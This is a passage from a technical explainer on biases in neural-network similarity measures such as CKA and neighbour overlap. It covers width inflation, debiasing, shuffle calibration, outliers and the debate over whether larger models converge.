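| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

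The correction helps a great deal in the early blocks but hardly at all from the fifth block on. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks really differ in these later blocks because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of images. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the last three blocks the trained pairs scored far below the random ones even after the correction. Random networks have no learned features to share, so the correction must have left some other source of similarity in place.

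The method assumes that a model's table is a multiple of the input table plus something unrelated. Cui and colleagues tested this by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity, which barely improved the fit. But that test only checks for a curved relationship with the overall pixel similarity of each pair of images. A deep layer might respond to whether both images have an edge in the same place, which no function of overall pixel similarity can capture. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's table instead of the input table, the share detected in block 5 rose from 4% to 78% against shuffled weights, but in block 4 it fell from 100% to 42% against noise.

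### Does the correction remove too much?

Two models may resemble the raw inputs because that resemblance is useful. If both have learned to sort photographs by brightness, pixel similarity reflects part of what they learned, and subtracting it makes them look less alike than they are. Cui and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with subtracting the previous layer's similarity, because doing so discards what all the earlier layers contributed.

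Their fine-tuning results suggest that the correction often removes more noise than signal. They fine-tuned a language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English. The correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. For four styles of image, it rose from 0.80 to 0.90. However, each of these correlations depends on the order of only four domains. In a test of whether similar networks also have similar accuracy on distorted images, the average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

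The corrected score is therefore best read as agreement beyond what the raw inputs would predict, not as the true similarity. It also depends on how the researcher measures input similarity. Pixels are an obvious basis for comparing images, but text has no equally obvious one. Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected scores shows readers how much of the agreement depends on that choice.

### Why wider models get higher CKA scores

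CKA can be high even when the two models' inputs are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this to the ratio between a layer's width and the number of inputs. The size of the effect is easy to derive for random data.

Fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent random numbers that have mean 0 and variance 1, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns each. Every entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products, so its average square is $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, which makes the numerator of CKA about $d^2n$. In $X^\top X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, and the other entries, roughly $d^2$ of them, again have an average square of $n$. The sum of squares is therefore about $dn^2+d^2n$, and the same holds for $Y$. This gives

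$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2n}{dn^2+d^2n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With as many neurons as inputs, two unrelated tables score 0.5.

Neighbour overlap behaves differently. It lists each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models and measures the average share that the lists have in common. If the models are unrelated, any neighbour on A's list has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being on B's, so the expected overlap is also $k/(n-1)$. The number of neurons doesn't matter. With 1,024 inputs and 10 neighbours, the chance levels are:

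| Neurons per layer | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, it would take nearly 78,000 inputs to get CKA's chance level below 0.05. RSA largely avoids this problem. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, its score for unrelated data stayed near zero at every width.

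Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula in which the width no longer appears. The average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1},\qquad p=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in the $i$-th direction. The quantity $p$ is an effective number of dimensions, equal to 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. A layer with 4,096 neurons but only 50 effective dimensions would have a chance level of about 0.05 with 1,024 inputs, not 0.80.

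Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. If the true CKA is $t$, the same calculation gives a measured score of about

$$\frac{nt+d}{n+d}=b+(1-b)\,t,\qquad b=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

A true CKA of 0.25 appears as 0.63 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and as 0.85 when there are four times as many neurons as inputs.

### Debiased CKA

In random data, the inflation comes entirely from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which contain each activation's inner product with itself. These entries are large and positive in any model, so the two diagonals always agree. Debiased CKA sets them to zero. Writing $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the tables without their diagonals, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it uses

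$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1\cdot\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\cdot\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right)$$

and divides $H(K,L)$ by $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms take over the job of subtracting averages. Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated data, so it can come out slightly negative.

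Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The approximation they cite gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. Debiased CKA stayed near zero for all of them. They then compared image models with recordings of people's brains. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, but for magnetic recordings it was just as high after they shuffled the recordings among the images. Debiased CKA showed no agreement for the magnetic recordings and a small amount for brain scans.

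The same error could lead to a false accusation of copying. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods that use similarity scores to tell whether one language model was derived from another. These methods often use few inputs and very wide layers, so unrelated representations can get high CKA scores. Debiasing largely removes this problem.

Even debiased CKA is still biased, because no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows. It can also be far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons, even if the two systems are perfectly aligned. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) proposes a further correction for this. Missing neurons are mainly a problem for brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every neuron in an AI model's layer.

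### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should match, so they compare all pairs and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 48-layer model have 1,152 pairs, and picking the highest of that many scores inflates the result, just as picking the best prompt format does. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models with unrelated activations, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

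Taking the highest of many debiased CKA scores inflates the result only slightly if there are enough inputs. Shi and colleagues show that the score's standard deviation under random pairing is about $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. The highest of 1,000 independent scores would then be about 0.004 too high on average, compared with about 0.09 for 50 inputs. Ordinary CKA has a bigger problem, because its chance level is higher for layers with many effective dimensions. Taking the maximum therefore favours those layers, whether or not they match well.

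### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with a single procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score with the rows of the two tables correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that model A's activation for one input meets model B's activation for another, and recalculate the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5% of all the scores, including the original.
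4. Report the calibrated score, which is zero if $s$ is below the threshold and otherwise

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

Suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two wide models have a CKA of 0.82 with a threshold of 0.80. The calibrated scores are 0.20 for the small pair and 0.10 for the wide pair, so the wide models no longer look more alike. The rescaling makes sense because it reverses the formula for width inflation above, except that it uses a threshold slightly higher than the average chance score.

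If the reported score is the maximum over layer pairs, the researcher must shuffle all of B's layers in the same way and take the maximum again after every shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still leaves the score somewhat inflated. If the inputs come in groups, the shuffling must also preserve those groups, or the test may find similarity too easily.

### Do larger models really become more alike?

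Gröger and colleagues used their method to test whether models become more alike as they become more capable, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. They gave 1,024 images to 17 vision models and the images' captions to 12 language models, then compared all 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly the best layer pair's score correlated with the language model's capability.

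| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap (10 neighbours) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both linear CKA and neighbour overlap, but the increase in CKA with capability was weaker. Most pairs scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on distances or overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Their statement that the CKA trend disappears is too strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

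Shi and colleagues reply that calibration can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for a maximum over layers, even if the best match is elsewhere. Suppose the middle layers of two small models have a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, but another layer pair has a chance level of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.40, the calibrated maximum is 0.17. In a larger pair of models, the middle layers reach 0.60 with the same chance level of 0.10, but the other layer pair's chance level rises to 0.55, and the threshold rises with it. The calibrated maximum falls to 0.11, although calibrating the middle layers alone would show a rise from 0.44 to 0.56.

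They tested this on four families of language models, measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so neither family's trend can be statistically significant by itself.

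The two teams also disagree about debiased CKA. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06. A small change is expected, because debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so shuffling should subtract almost the same small amount from every score. The other team's fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is therefore hard to explain. The teams measure trends differently, but that doesn't account for the large effect of shuffling in one case.

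Neighbour overlap isn't fully reliable either, because it depends on preprocessing and on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues found that its trend in BLOOMZ's middle layers was 0.84 with the usual preprocessing, which clips extreme values and scales every activation to the same length. With scaling alone, the overlap trend reversed to −0.92, and the CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, partly because an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so the test depends on finer distinctions between inputs.

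Another reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), accepts the calibration but disputes the contrast between local and global similarity. It compares models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The overlap between two models' trees also grew with capability after calibration. Adding a moderately strict requirement that the lengths of shared links agree left only about 6% of the score, for both neighbours and trees. The paper concludes that models agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

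Tree overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly measures neighbour overlap again. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared. This helps explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

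Some evidence suggests the choice of measure matters less in other settings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that debiased CKA and chance-corrected neighbour overlap rank the agreement between language-model families in the same order. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task using no more neurons than they need, agreement up to a linear map implies agreement between individual neurons. Today's large models may be far from meeting those conditions. On current evidence, agreement about neighbours grows with capability under the standard preprocessing, but it is still unclear whether the overall layout converges.

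### Why shuffling does not correct for shared inputs

Shuffling tests only whether two models' activations are related at all. Two untrained networks given the same photographs have related activations, because both preserve some of the photographs' similarities. Shuffling removes this relationship, so the shared input raises the original score but not the threshold calculated from the shuffled data.

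A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose both networks are random linear maps with $d$ neurons, and the inputs have $p$ effective dimensions. The calculation for random data carries over with $p$ in place of $n$, and the true CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{p+d}.$$

With 512 neurons and inputs that have 10 effective dimensions, two random networks score about 0.98. Adding more inputs doesn't lower this score. With 10,000 inputs, the chance level under shuffling is only about 0.001, so the calibrated score would also be about 0.98.

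In one experiment that seems to contradict this, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. For linear maps, the formula predicts such a result only if the inputs have many more effective dimensions than the networks have neurons. Photographs are much more structured than random numbers, so the result probably doesn't carry over to them. Neither Gröger and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues calibrated the similarity of untrained networks on photographs, which would test this directly. Indirect evidence supports the formula's prediction. Untrained networks partly matched the acoustic map in the vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski, and Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance.

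The shared-input problem is smaller when one model sees an image and the other reads its caption, because the two inputs have no pixels in common. But a score above the shuffled baseline still shows only rough agreement. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) replaces every caption with a similar one from the same collection. Human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong for their images, yet CKA and neighbour overlap kept most of their margin over the baseline. Much of the measured agreement therefore concerns broad subject matter, such as whether a picture shows food or a street, rather than the particular picture.

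### A few outlying activations

None of these corrections protects CKA against extreme activations. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compares a set of activations with a copy with 2% of its points disturbed. As the disturbance grew, CKA fell to nearly zero, although the other 98% of the points were identical.

This is because an activation's inner product with itself is the square of its norm, and CKA squares it again. Take 1,000 activations of norm 1 spread evenly over 50 directions, and enlarge one of them to a norm of 10. That activation accounts for about 40% of the summed squares of $K$. Setting the diagonal to zero, as debiased CKA does, reduces its share to about 17%, which is still far too much for one input in a thousand. An outlier in only one model lowers the score, but if both models have an outlier on the same input, as can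 happen at the first token of a text, the score can rise.

Neighbour overlap also fell to nearly zero in that experiment, which is surprising, because moving a few points far away should leave most lists of neighbours intact. The drop would make sense if the lists used inner products instead of distances, because an activation with an enormous norm would then count as a close neighbour of about half the other points. Rank-based RSA should be more robust, because disturbing 2% of the inputs affects only about 4% of the pairs.

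Scaling every activation to the same length removes these outliers. To keep the information in the lengths, a researcher can instead recalculate the score without the 1% or 2% of inputs whose activations are longest. If the score changes a lot, the original score depended more on those few inputs than on the rest.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on what the researcher wants to know:

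| Question | Comparison or correction |
|---|---|
| Are the two models' activations related at all? | Shuffled inputs |
| Do the models agree on details as well as broad topics? | Inputs re-paired with similar ones |
| Do they agree beyond the similarity of the raw inputs? | Regression on the input similarities |
| Did training make them more alike? | Untrained networks of the same designs, given the same inputs |
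| Do larger models agree more? | Debiased CKA at layers fixed in advance, alongside neighbour overlap |

Two checkpoints of one model would beat the shuffles even if fine-tuning had changed a great deal, so the first question is hardly worth asking about them. Comparing them with untrained networks is more useful, at least in early layers. In deep layers this comparison can mislead, because Cui and colleagues found that random networks resembled one another more than trained ones did.

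Shuffling works for any score, so researchers can also apply it to one calculated after subtracting the input similarities. For the 20 photographs, this would show how much of the corrected 0.43 and 0.72 is due to the small sample. Corrected scores still depend on the chosen dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* finds that versions of CKA focused on close neighbours depend more on which images are used than linear CKA does.
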